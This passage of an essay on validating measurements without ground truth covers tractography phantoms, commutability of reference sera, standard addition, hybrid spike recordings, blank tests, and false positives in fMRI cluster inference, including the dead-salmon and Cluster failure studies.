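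The phantom's makers used tractography to find the bundles that tractography programs then had to recover. Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour programs similar to the one they used. That possible bias makes a ranking of the programs less trustworthy, but it hardly weakens the finding about false bundles. The phantom contains only routes that some tractography program had already followed, so it was probably easier than a real brain. The organisers also warn against expecting the same error rates in real scans.

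### Mistakes in the scoring

The phantom's original scoring procedure had faults. It assigned each streamline to the nearest of the 25 true bundles, if that bundle was close enough. Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023), in *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, ran the procedure on the true bundles. The true bundles scored 95% overlap and 9% overreach, when they should have scored 100% and 0%.

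The program had assigned some streamlines to the wrong bundle. It often assigned streamlines from the posterior commissure, a thin bundle connecting the two halves of the brain, to the corpus callosum, a much larger bundle that also connects them, because it looked for the corpus callosum first. The reference bundles also contained broken and looping streamlines, so similar errors in a submission could count as correct.

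Renauld and colleagues removed about 5% of the reference streamlines and merged some bundles that were too alike to separate, leaving 21 bundles. They then required each streamline to end in the right two regions and to stay inside a generous envelope around the bundle. The cleaned reference now received a perfect score. The number of submissions credited with finding the posterior commissure rose from 2 under the old scoring to 25 under the new. For the anterior commissure, another thin bundle, the number rose from 12 to 22. These detections rested on few streamlines, however, with only 172 in the posterior commissure across all submissions.

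The average share of valid streamlines only fell from 54% to 53%, and submissions moved by an average of two places in a ranking of 96, although one fell 13 places. The main conclusion still held, but anyone who had used the original scores to study a particular small bundle could have been badly misled.

Renauld and colleagues stopped using the number of invalid bundles as a score because it depends heavily on how a program groups stray streamlines, and a few misplaced ones can raise it quickly. The totals of 88 and 102 are therefore both rather uncertain. But the evidence for false connections doesn't depend on those totals, since nearly half of the submitted streamlines were invalid under either scoring system, and certain false bundles appeared in most submissions.

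Organisers could easily test their scoring method before a competition opens by scoring the true answer itself. They could also score deliberately damaged copies of it, with one bundle missing or two bundles joined wrongly, and check that the marks fall by the right amount.

### A phantom on which tractography did well

Six years later, another competition gave a much better result. *Tractography passes the test* (Girard, Rafael-Patiño and colleagues, 2023) describes the DiSCo challenge, whose organisers simulated water particles moving in and around about 12,000 tiny tubes. The tubes joined pairs of regions on the surface of the phantom. Fourteen teams submitted 111 sets of estimates of the strength of every connection, defined as the total cross-sectional area of its tubes. Each team's best set correlated with the true strengths at 0.95 on average.

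Tractography had not solved the bottleneck problem in the meantime. The phantoms and the tasks were different:

| | 2015 challenge | DiSCo challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Bundles | 25, copied from a human brain | 26 in the test phantom, made of invented tubes |
| Possible false connections | 1,250 | 94 |
| Detail | Some bundles only one or two voxels wide | 40 voxels across a phantom 1 mm wide |
| Diffusion measurements | 32 directions at one setting | 360, over four settings |
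| Simulated scanner faults | Noise, distortion, ghost images, head movement | Noise |
| Main question | Which bundles exist and where they run | How strong each connection is |

Part of the contrast is arithmetic. The average submission in 2015 reported about 7% of the possible false connections. At the same rate, a DiSCo team would report about seven of the 94 possible false connections, alongside as many as 26 true ones. A method that rejected false connections equally well on both phantoms would therefore report mostly false connections on the first and mostly true ones on the second. Researchers who map real brains usually divide them into many more than 16 regions, so their work is closer to the first case.

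The DiSCo teams also received a training phantom whose true connections were given. Two teams used it to choose a cutoff below which they discarded weak connections, and their best submissions contained no false connections. Researchers scanning a patient cannot set a cutoff this way because they do not know the patient's true connections.

The correlation also hides some serious errors. After the organisers removed every estimate below 5% of a submission's largest, all 111 submissions missed one real connection, and at least 95% missed each of two others. These three connections were among the weakest in the phantom and ran through its crowded centre. Strong connections have the most influence on a correlation, so estimates that omitted these three but were otherwise perfect would still score about 0.99. Most submissions also contained the same two false connections between neighbouring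 regions, probably because the software had joined parts of two real bundles. The same mistake occurred in 2015, on a phantom with more opportunities to make it.

Girard and colleagues accept that their phantom oversimplifies the brain. They cite a comparison in monkeys in which tractography correlated only 0.59 with connections that anatomists had traced by injecting dyes or similar substances. The DiSCo result is still useful because it shows that the methods can recover connection strengths when the data are good and the choices few. But a phantom can expose only the difficulties that its makers built into it, so passing this test doesn't show that tractography would pass others. Neither competition measured how often a connection in a real scan is false.

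### Learning the phantom by heart

The 2015 phantom contains only one brain, and its true streamlines are public. This has become a problem as researchers have turned to machine learning, where a program learns to draw streamlines from examples. *TractoTransformer* (2025) presents a program trained on 80% of the phantom's true streamlines and then tested on the same phantom, where 82% of its connections were valid. The program in *DDTracking* (2025) learned from scans of real people instead, to avoid training on the test's answers.

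Renauld, Poulin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography*, measured how much the leak matters. Their best program, which had also learned from the phantom's answers, found all 21 bundles, and 96.5% of its streamlines were valid. Its average Dice score was 91%. This score combines overlap and overreach:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap + overreach).

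The 2015 submissions averaged about 41% under the new scoring, and a similar program that another group had trained on real scans reached 59%.

The researchers then left one bundle out of the training examples and tested the program again. Its score for the missing bundle fell from 86% to 0% when they left out the anterior commissure, and from 86% to 4% when they left out the corpus callosum, the largest bundle in the phantom. The program had learned which routes to draw and could barely find one it had not seen, although the scan still contained the evidence for it. On real brains, whose true routes are unknown, it drew visibly false streamlines through the brainstem, where it had drawn none on the phantom.

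A high score on a familiar phantom can mean that the instrument works, or that its makers have fitted it to the phantom. Leaving out a bundle distinguishes the two, as does using a new phantom whose answers the organisers keep secret. Tractography has few phantoms with secret answers. *Millennium Pathways for Tractography* (Descoteaux, Schilling and colleagues, 2025), a plan by the field's new international society, lists a "virtual brain" among its goals. It would combine microscopy, dissection and diffusion scans, ideally from several brains, so that its bundles would no longer come from tractography alone. According to the plan, researchers will have to agree on how much evidence they need to accept a tract as real before anyone can build it.

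## Checking that the test object behaves like the real one

A phantom is a good test only if the instrument responds to it as it responds to the real thing. Tractography did much better on invented tubes than on a simulated brain, and neither score measures how well it does on patients. Laboratory medicine has the same problem with the reference sera it uses to check blood tests, but it can measure how serious the problem is.

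A reference material is *commutable* if, across different measurement methods, a given amount of the measured substance produces the same response in the material as in patients' samples. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration*, stress that commutability depends on both the material and the pair of methods being compared, so a serum can be commutable for one pair and not for another. According to a 2020 podcast from the journal *Clinical Chemistry*, staff at the New York State Department of Health introduced the term in 1973.

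Reference sera differ from patients' blood because producers often pool the blood of many donors, add more of the substance to imitate disease, and freeze-dry the mixture or add stabilisers. As a result, two methods that agree on patients' blood may disagree on the serum. The reverse can also happen, and a check with the serum would then miss a real fault. *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera* (2021) reports that control materials introduced average biases of −42% to +12%, after correction for the systematic differences between assays.

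### The difference-in-bias test

A working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine has published a procedure for testing commutability. Miller, Schimmel and colleagues (2017), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1*, describe the design, and Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, give the statistics. It goes roughly as follows:

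1. Decide how large a discrepancy doctors could tolerate, and set a limit C from that before measuring anything.
2. Collect samples from at least 30 patients, with concentrations on both sides of the reference material's.
3. Measure every sample two or three times with both methods, in random order, and measure the reference material at five or more places in the same run.
4. Subtract one method's result from the other's for each patient, and average these differences. This is the bias between the methods on patients.
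5. Calculate the same bias for the reference material, and subtract the patients' bias from it. Call the result d.

The uncertainty of d is

U = 1.9 × √[(s₁² + s₂²)/p + s²/n],

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of each method's averages for the material across its p places in the run, and s is the standard deviation of the differences across n patients. The factor 1.9 makes the interval d ± U wide enough to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. If the whole interval lies within ±C, the material is commutable for these two methods. If the whole interval lies outside, it is not, and if the interval straddles the limit, the test is inconclusive.

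In an example with invented numbers, a routine method reads 4% higher than a reference method on average across 40 patients, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6%. On the reference serum, the routine method reads 15% higher, and each method's averages have a standard deviation of 1.5% across five places in the run. Then d is 15 − 4 = 11%, and U is 1.9 × √[(1.5² + 1.5²)/5 + 6²/40], or about 2.5%. The interval d ± U runs from 8.5% to 13.5%, which is entirely above the limit of 6%, so the serum fails. With the same U, a serum with a d of 2% would have passed, and one with a d of 5% would have been inconclusive.

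If the manufacturer recalibrated the routine method to give the correct value for the failed serum, patients' results would go from 4% too high to about 10% too low.

This procedure doesn't require knowing the true concentration in anybody's blood, which makes it attractive for instruments without ground truth. For the same reason, it can't detect an error common to both methods. If processing the serum lowers both methods' readings by 20%, d doesn't change and the serum can still pass. To reduce this risk, laboratories use a reference method that responds very little to other substances in the sample, if one exists.

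An older test passes a material if its results fall inside a band expected to contain 95% of patients' results. An imprecise method widens the band, so a material can pass simply because the method is imprecise. In *Recommendations for setting a criterion and assessing commutability of sample materials*, Sandberg, Fauskanger and colleagues (2023) still recommend a version of this test for samples used in laboratory quality schemes, but they limit how much the two methods being compared may differ in their response to substances other than the one being measured.

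### Six reference sera for vitamin D

*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)* (Wise, Cavalier and colleagues, 2025) applied the new procedure to blood tests for vitamin D. These tests are meant to measure the sum of two forms of 25-hydroxyvitamin D, D2 and D3. People who take D2 supplements can have a lot of D2 in their blood. Seventeen of the tests were ligand binding assays, in which an antibody or another protein captures the vitamin. Nine used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. The laboratories measured blood from 50 healthy donors and six new reference sera from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also supplied reference values for all the samples.

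The researchers based their limit on a medical need. According to earlier work by Cavalier and others, a doctor needs a test with an uncertainty below 13.6% to recognise the change caused by a vitamin supplement. The working group proposes allowing three eighths of this uncertainty, or 5.1%, for the reference material and multiplying by √3 to convert it to a maximum bias, which gives a limit of 8.8%. Studies of other substances have used limits from 4% to 23.7%, so a verdict of "commutable" means little unless the limit is also given.

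None of the sera failed with any of the mass spectrometry tests, although several results were inconclusive. The ligand binding assays did much worse:

| Reference serum | Distinctive feature | Ligand binding assays with which it failed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| SRM 2969 | Little vitamin D (13.9 ng/mL) | 3 |
| SRM 2970 | 71% of the vitamin D is D2 | 7 |
| SRM 1949, non-pregnant women | 212 µg/mL of binding protein | 2 |
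| SRM 1949, first trimester | 287 µg/mL of binding protein | 4 |
| SRM 1949, second trimester | 350 µg/mL of binding protein | 9 |
| SRM 1949, third trimester | 383 µg/mL of binding protein | 12 |

One passage of the paper lists one fewer failure for each of the first two sera. SRM 2969 failed with the Affimedix, bioMérieux and Diazyme assays. SRM 2970 failed with two assays from Abbott, two from IDS, and one each from bioMérieux, DiaSorin and Siemens. It clearly passed with only three. The sera from all three trimesters passed only with Abbott's two assays, which use the same reagents, though one of those results was slightly inconclusive.

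Assays that detect only part of the D2 in a sample can explain the failures of SRM 2970. Earlier work had found that one of Abbott's assays detects only 64% of it. The serum contains 9.6 ng/mL of D3 and 23.5 ng/mL of D2, so an assay like this would read about 25 ng/mL (9.6 + 0.64 × 23.5) when the true total is about 33 ng/mL.

The likely cause for SRM 1949 is the protein that carries vitamin D in the blood, which increases during pregnancy. An assay has to free the vitamin from this protein before capturing it, and the number of failures rises with the amount of protein. In a separate study that Wise and colleagues cite, assays from Roche, DiaSorin and Siemens read 28%, 40% and 51% too low on pregnant women's own blood. So the reference serum probably behaved much like the blood it came from, and failed because the 50 comparison donors were not pregnant. Wise and colleagues blame the assays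 rather than the sera. They are probably right, although measuring individual pregnant women's samples in the same run would have tested this directly.

Whether SRM 2970 behaves like real blood samples also depends on which donors researchers compare it with. Eight of the 50 donors had a lot of D2 in their blood. By the older test, SRM 2970 passed with Abbott's Alinity assay when the comparison included these eight and failed when it didn't. The assay was inaccurate on their blood too, and their scattered results widened the band.

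### Using a serum that nobody has shown to be commutable

Organisers of quality schemes send the same sample to many laboratories and compare the answers. *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability* (2024), an opinion article from the German quality-assurance society INSTAND and several universities, argues that organisers cannot test every batch for commutability, meaning whether it behaves like real patient samples. They would need fresh blood from at least 30 people for each substance, including people with abnormal values, and it would be wrong to draw large amounts from severely ill patients for this purpose. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* (2026) reports a planning calculation that called for even more samples, with 80 patients' samples measured in triplicate and 40 measurements of the control.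 Even then, a material with a bias of 10% had only about an 80% chance of passing when the allowed limit was 20%.

A serum of unknown commutability can still show whether a laboratory is using its method properly. Each reading is the sum of the true value, the method's usual bias, the effect of the processed serum on that method, and the laboratory's own error. If their reagents are equivalent, laboratories that use the same method differ only in the last part. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the serum's reference value is 100 and the laboratories using one method average 82. A laboratory that reports 81 agrees with its peers, while one that reports 95 probably has a problem, even though 95 is closer to the reference value.

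The organisers can't tell from this whether the method reads 18% too low on patients' blood or only on the serum. One compromise is to send out unprocessed human serum occasionally. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (2026) describes a survey that included four such samples alongside two processed ones. For sodium, the organisers accepted a processed material if its average bias differed from that of the unprocessed samples by no more than 1.5%.

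### Adding a known signal to a real specimen

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the real specimen and adding a known signal to it. Chemists call their version *standard addition*. Suppose salt in a seawater sample weakens an instrument's response to lead. The sample gives a signal of 0.30, which rises to 0.50 after the chemist adds 10 µg/L of lead. Each microgram per litre therefore adds 0.02 in this water, so the original sample contained 0.30 / 0.02, or 15 µg/L. An ordinary calibration in pure water, where each microgram per litre adds 0.03, would have given 10 µg/L.

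This corrects for a change in the instrument's sensitivity, but not for a constant background. If another substance contributes 0.06 to both signals, the chemist still calculates 15, but the true value is 12. The added lead must also respond like the lead already there, and it may not if the original lead is bound to particles.

Neuroscientists do something similar with recordings from electrodes in the brain. One electrode picks up brief electrical pulses (spikes) from several nearby neurons, and *spike sorting* software tries to work out which neuron produced each spike. To find out which spikes came from a particular neuron, an experimenter can put a second probe in or against it. This is slow, and according to *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters* (2020), it usually gives the true spikes of one neuron per recording. Researchers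 can instead make a *hybrid* recording by adding artificial spikes at known times to a real recording, which keeps the real noise and overlapping spikes.

*Spike sorting with Kilosort4* (2024) describes how the makers of one sorting program added artificial spikes to real recordings. They ran the program on three recordings and calculated the average spike shape of each well-separated neuron. They then chose 100 of these shapes at random and added them back eight recording sites above or below their original position. The added spikes came at about two a second, and their rate rose and fell with the activity in the recording. The team used recordings in which the probe had hardly moved, because otherwise the real spikes would have drifted while the added ones stayed in place.

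Hybrid recordings also have limits. *Efficient and reproducible pipelines for spike sorting large-scale electrophysiology data* (2026) advises adding only a few artificial neurons at a time, because more would alter the recording, which is supposed to stay realistic. The score also covers only the added neurons, so mistakes about the original ones are not counted. In the Kilosort4 test, the spike shapes came from neurons that Kilosort4 had already separated. As with the phantom whose bundles came from tractography, this probably makes the test easier than the real task and may favour the program that supplied the shapes.

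### Electrical pulses in patients' brains

The most direct example comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Software estimates where in the brain the voltages arise, but many patterns of activity could produce the same voltages, so the estimate depends on assumptions and settings. *Simultaneous human intracerebral stimulation and HD-EEG, ground-truth for source localization methods* (Mikulan, Russo and colleagues, 2020) tested such software on seven patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had already put thin electrodes into the patients' brains to plan their treatment, and scans showed where each electrode's contacts were. In 61 sessions, the researchers sent half-millisecond pulses between neighbouring contacts while 256 sensors recorded from the scalp.

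For each session they calculated 4,800 estimates, using three localisation methods, four sets of scalp sensors and 400 combinations of other settings. The best estimate in each session was off by 5.39 mm on average (range 2.30 to 12.16 mm). Across all settings, errors generally ranged from about 2 to 50 mm.

The average of 5.39 mm is for the best estimate, which Mikulan and colleagues picked by comparing all 4,800 with the true location. Nobody knows that location when the signal comes from a patient's natural brain activity, so the average doesn't measure how accurately EEG locates such activity. Few settings produced the best estimate. Even eLORETA, the localisation method that matched it in the most sessions (32), did so with only about 6% of its settings in those sessions. Choosing the settings on some patients and testing them on others would give a fairer figure, and the public dataset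 allows this.

The test also showed that error increased with depth, which an average would hide. With minimum norm estimation, the error grew by about 0.7 mm for every millimetre of depth below the skin, compared with 0.16 mm for eLORETA. A researcher studying deep parts of the brain could use this difference to choose between the two methods, if natural activity behaves the same way.

It is uncertain whether the pulses behave like natural brain activity, because they are artificial, and Mikulan and colleagues warn against generalising from them carelessly. A pulse starts between two contacts a few millimetres apart, while natural activity can spread over a larger area and overlap with activity elsewhere. The researchers would not have known the true location if they had used the brain's own rhythms, because a rhythm that reaches a contact may have arisen somewhere else. Weber's critics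 had a similar difficulty with the electrostatic pulses they used in place of gravitational waves, and it also arises with AI models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* (2024) describes a later dataset from 36 patients that includes the brain's own responses to such pulses. These responses are more lifelike, but the implanted electrodes record only where surgeons needed to place them.

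Researchers could check how realistic the pulses are by borrowing the difference-in-bias test. They would measure the distance between two localisation methods' estimates of where the pulses originate, then do the same for natural activity from the same region. If the distance were 8 mm for the pulses and 25 mm for natural activity, for example, at least one method would be responding differently to the two kinds of signal, and its accuracy on the pulses would be a poor guide to its accuracy on natural activity. If the distances were similar, the pulses would pass the test, although both methods could still be misplacing natural activity in the same direction.

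## Testing where there is nothing to find

A *null test* requires neither a known value, as a phantom does, nor a second method, as a test of commutability does. The experimenter runs the whole measurement procedure on something that doesn't contain the measurand and counts how often the instrument still gives a positive result. Weber ran one by accident when he found coincidences between records made four hours apart.

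### Blanks and detection limits

Chemists run null tests routinely with a *blank*, a sample prepared in the usual way but without the substance of interest. Blanks rarely read exactly zero, because reagents contain impurities and detectors are noisy. The *limit of blank* is the highest reading that a blank is likely to give. According to *Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays*, laboratories usually measure 10 to 20 blanks and calculate

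limit of blank = mean of the blanks + 1.645 × their standard deviation.

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 5% of blanks will exceed this limit. But a sample whose average reading sits exactly at the limit would fall below it half the time, so the smallest amount that the method can reliably detect must be higher. To find it, the laboratory also measures samples containing a little of the substance:

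limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of the low samples.

Suppose blanks in a test for lead average 0.20 µg/L with a standard deviation of 0.10, and low-concentration samples have a standard deviation of 0.12. The limit of blank is then 0.36 µg/L and the limit of detection is 0.56 µg/L. A common shortcut uses only the blanks and sets the limit of detection at 3.29 times their standard deviation (2 × 1.645). *Statistical characterization of multiple-reaction monitoring mass spectrometry (MRM-MS) assays for quantitative proteomics* traces this shortcut to a 1968 paper by Currie. It assumes that low-concentration samples vary as much as blanks do and that the chemist has subtracted the blanks' average.

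The choice of blank matters too. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 readings of blank sputum for a test that detects a bacterial molecule in sputum. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* used a salt solution as the blank for a blood test. It set the limit of blank at the 95th percentile of 60 ranked readings, which was 0.000. This suggests that the reagents don't produce a false signal on their own, but plasma contains many other proteins, and a salt solution can't show whether the test responds to any of them.

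A 5% error rate also adds up over many tests. A laboratory that checks pure water for 100 pesticides, each with its own limit of blank, will falsely detect five of them on average. Brain imaging has this problem on a much larger scale.

### A dead salmon

Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In the usual analysis, software tests each voxel separately to see whether its signal follows the task the person in the scanner is doing. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

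A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. Noise alone would produce a p-value that low less than once in a thousand tests. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity.

At that threshold, chance alone should produce about eight active voxels (8,064 × 0.001). If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be

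1 − (1 − 0.001)^8,064 = 0.9997.

The software had smoothed the images, so neighbouring voxels tended to rise and fall together. Requiring a small cluster was therefore much weaker protection against false positives than it would have been with independent voxels, which would hardly ever pass the threshold in adjacent groups of three.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the whole scan (the *family-wise error rate*) at 5%, a voxel in the salmon would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006, to count as active. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections. One also controls the family-wise error rate but allows for the smoothness of the image, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported. Neither left any active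 voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

Every major software package already offered such corrections. Yet Bennett and colleagues reported in the journal version, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, that 26% of the 2008 fMRI studies they examined in *NeuroImage* and 38% of those in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* did not use one.

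The dead salmon scan is good evidence against uncorrected thresholds but very weak evidence that the corrections work. Even with a correction that produces false positives in 40% of scans, most scans of dead salmon would show no activity. Measuring the false positive rate takes thousands of scans, preferably of living subjects.

### Resting brains and imaginary tasks

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson used publicly archived scans of healthy people who had lain in the scanner without any task. They analysed the scans as though the people had been following a timetable, for instance 10 seconds of activity and 10 of rest. Nobody had shown them a timetable, so there was no reason for their brain activity to match it.

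The scans came from 499 people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu. For each combination of settings, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups, usually of 20 or 40 people, and ran the standard software on each. Some analyses tested for activity common to one group, and others for a difference between two groups. Altogether, the researchers ran about three million analyses. The false-positive rate for each combination is the share of its 1,000 analyses that detected any effect. If the true rate is 5%, the measured rate should fall between 3.65% and 6.35% about 95% of the time (5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000)).

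They mainly tested *cluster inference*, the most popular correction. The software keeps every voxel that passes a fairly lenient threshold, such as p < 0.01 or p < 0.001. It then groups adjacent ones into clusters and reports only the clusters larger than noise would be likely to produce. The standard programs (SPM, FSL and AFNI) calculated this minimum size from a mathematical model of the noise.

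The typical ranges for clusters in the table come from Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, who maintain AFNI and summarised Eklund's published data:

| Method | False-positive rate (should be 5%) |
|---|---|
| Separate voxels, corrected | Usually at or below 5% |
| Clusters, first threshold 0.001 | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters, first threshold 0.01 | Mostly 15–40%, 70% in the worst case |
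| Permutation test | About 5% for two groups, up to 40% in the worst case for one group |
| Clusters of 10 voxels at 0.001, no calculated minimum | Well above 50% |

The main cause was an assumption about how noise in one voxel relates to noise in another. The programs assumed that the correlation between two voxels a distance r apart is e^(−r²/2b²), where b measures the smoothness of the image. This curve falls almost to zero within a few centimetres. In real scans the correlation has a much longer tail, which Cox and colleagues could fit by mixing in a second term:

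correlation = a × e^(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × e^(−r/c).

With illustrative values of b = 5 mm, c = 15 mm and a = 0.8, the correlation at 20 mm is 0.05, compared with 0.0003 under the old formula. Noise therefore forms larger clusters than the programs allowed for, and the programs reported some of these clusters as activity. A lenient first threshold makes this worse because it produces large clusters, whose size depends more on the tail. The programs also treated smoothness as uniform across the brain, but it varies.

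A permutation test avoids both assumptions. To compare two groups, the software randomly shuffles people between them, repeats the analysis, and records the largest cluster. Thousands of shuffles show how large these clusters get when group membership makes no difference, so each study includes its own null test. The software reports a cluster from the real grouping only if it is larger than 95% of those from the shuffles. With only one group, shuffling is impossible, so the software flips the signs of randomly chosen people's results instead. This requires errors to be symmetric around zero, and it worked less well.

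### The 40,000 studies

*Cluster failure* originally said its results cast doubt on "some 40,000 fMRI studies", roughly the size of the whole literature. Newspapers repeated the number. The researchers asked the journal for a correction. It first declined, then published one that changed the phrase to "a number of fMRI studies" and limited the likely effect to "weakly significant" results.

In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols says he regrets the number and gives his own rough estimate. He assumes that 80% of 40,000 papers contained data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those used clusters, and 24% of those used a first threshold of 0.01 or looser. That leaves about 3,600 papers. By the same arithmetic, about 13,000 papers used no correction at all, which is arguably worse. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols later estimated 2,500 out of 23,000 in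 *Cluster failure revisited* (2018).

Cox and colleagues objected that a false-positive rate of "up to 70%" was the single worst result among more than 3,000, and that by the same standard the permutation test had a rate of "up to 40%". They also objected to the attention given to a 15-year-old bug in AFNI. Eklund and colleagues conceded both points in the letters that accompany Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data* (2017). Quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a view, and fixing the bug had lowered the rate only from 31.0% to 27.1% in one example. Still, a typical rate of 15–40% is three to eight times the nominal rate. The AFNI team confirmed the long tails in its own simulations, changed its noise model, and added a permutation test.

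Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston defended SPM in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), arguing that cluster inference fails only with a lenient first threshold, and that this was already well known and consistent with the theory, whose formulas are approximations. They are right that the serious failure occurs with the lenient threshold, but error rates at the stricter threshold of 0.001 were also usually above 5%. Roughly a quarter of cluster studies had used the lenient threshold, so the problem can't have been known well enough.

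None of this shows which published findings are false. In another of the 2017 letters, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada reanalysed real task data with a permutation method. Nearly all the clusters that the standard method had found at the 0.001 threshold remained significant, but at 0.01, only those with a corrected p below about 0.00001 reliably did.

### Choosing a null

A good null keeps every feature of the real data except the effect. If it lacks something else that causes errors, bad instruments will pass:

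| Null | What it lacks besides the effect |
|---|---|
| Salt water, for a blood test | The other substances in blood |
| Dead salmon | Heartbeat, breathing, spontaneous brain activity |
| Resting people with an imaginary task | Differences in how strongly people respond to a task |
| Two detectors' records, one shifted in time | Disturbances that reach both detectors at once |

The last row is Weber's own method of counting chance coincidences, which shifts one detector's record in time relative to the other's. The shift preserves each detector's noise, but it also removes coincidences caused by a power surge that shook both bars together. Weber could have mistaken such a coincidence for a gravitational wave in the unshifted records. Researchers use networks with random, untrained weights as nulls for tools that read AI models, and these networks raise the same question of what is missing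 besides the thing the tool is meant to detect.

The problem in the third row caused, or nearly caused, a real mistake. One of FSL's methods, FLAME1, often had a false-positive rate below 5% on the resting scans, where the other methods failed. FLAME1 estimates how much people's responses vary, and since nobody responds to an imaginary task, the true variation is zero. The estimate can't go below zero, so any error makes it too large, which makes FLAME1 too cautious. Eklund and colleagues then compared groups of people who had all done the same real task, so that responses varied between people but the groups did not differ. In this comparison, FLAME1 produced as many false positives as FSL's ordinary method.

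A null can also be unfair to the instrument if it contains some of the effect. The psychologist Scott Slotnick argued that resting scans aren't null data because a resting brain is active, and Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017). Brain activity such as daydreaming would matter in a one-group test only if it followed the imaginary timetable, and in a two-group test only if it differed systematically between groups drawn at random from the same people. Other critics suspected that the timetables were causing the false positives, since they were simple and identical for everyone. *Cluster failure revisited* used two imaginary tasks and gave each person a different random schedule, and the false-positive rates stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

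The researchers found that the data weren't entirely empty. In the Oulu scans, signals near a large vein at the top of the head often correlated with the imaginary tasks. Many people had this artefact in the same place, so it produced false positives in one-group tests but cancelled out in two-group tests. After the researchers trained a program to remove such artefacts, the permutation test's false positive rate fell to about 5%. It still seems better to keep veins in the null data, because real studies contain them too and a researcher who reports a vein as brain activity is wrong either way, though one could call the test unfair because the data contained a consistent signal.

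The result also applies only to the procedure the experimenter ran. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that the standard method's results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software converts the images. The original study left this at 2 mm, so a laboratory that uses another size needs to run the test again.

### Sensitivity and identification

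A lower false-positive rate isn't always better, because an instrument that never detects anything passes every null test. *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging cluster analysis* (2020) tests two versions of a method for estimating how much of a cluster is really active. On the Oulu scans, the older version had a false-positive rate of zero in most cases, and the new one had a rate consistent with the permitted 5%. The older version is probably stricter than it needs to be and so misses real activity. Correcting voxels separately has the same drawback, and researchers seldom do it even though it passed Eklund's test.

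Sensitivity also affects how far to trust a positive result. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments, and the effect they are looking for exists in 20. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the other 80 produce four false findings. If the method detects 80% of real effects, there are also 16 true findings, and four in five findings are correct. If it detects only 10%, there are two true findings, and two in three findings are wrong. A null test can't distinguish the two methods because they have the same false-positive rate. That takes a real effect of known size, such as the chemist's low samples or artificial spikes added to a recording.

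A null test also cannot show that an instrument has identified a signal correctly. The vitamin D assay that detects only 64% of D2 could still read zero on a blank. If people in a brain scanner pressed a button whenever they saw an angry face, a method with the right false-positive rate would find activity that reliably follows the task. That activity could come from recognising anger, from moving a finger, or from the angry photographs being brighter. Asking people to press the button for calm faces as well would rule out finger movement as the explanation, but not brightness.

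## Comparing methods that work in different ways

Researchers can check whether an instrument responds to the wrong thing by measuring the same quantity with another method, but the two methods have to be different enough that they are unlikely to share the same error. Regnault's air thermometers were too alike to reveal an error they shared. Two anxiety questionnaires may agree because both measure anxiety, or because some people tick "often" whatever the question is.

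*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible. Evidence of validity comes from agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Most comparisons fall between the two. For instance, comparing two halves of a questionnaire is slightly closer to a test of validity than giving the same questionnaire twice, because the questions in the two halves differ.

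Campbell and Fiske look for *convergent validity*, which is agreement between different methods meant to measure the same thing, and *discriminant validity*, which is low agreement between measures of things that theory says are different. Cronbach and Meehl had already used both kinds of evidence in their hypothetical example of an anxiety test. Campbell and Fiske added a way of arranging the correlations that shows how much of the agreement comes from the method. It requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

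### A matrix with two traits and two methods

Suppose psychologists measure anxiety and irritability in a large group of people, using a questionnaire and ratings by a friend. In this invented example, 50% of the variation in every set of scores reflects the trait, 30% reflects the method and 20% is random error. The method's share might come from people who describe themselves harshly on every question, or from friends who rate someone they dislike. The true correlation between the two traits is 0.30, and the two methods' biases are unrelated to each other and to the traits. The scores then correlate as follows, with reliabilities in parentheses:

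| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Irritability, questionnaire | Anxiety, friend | Irritability, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
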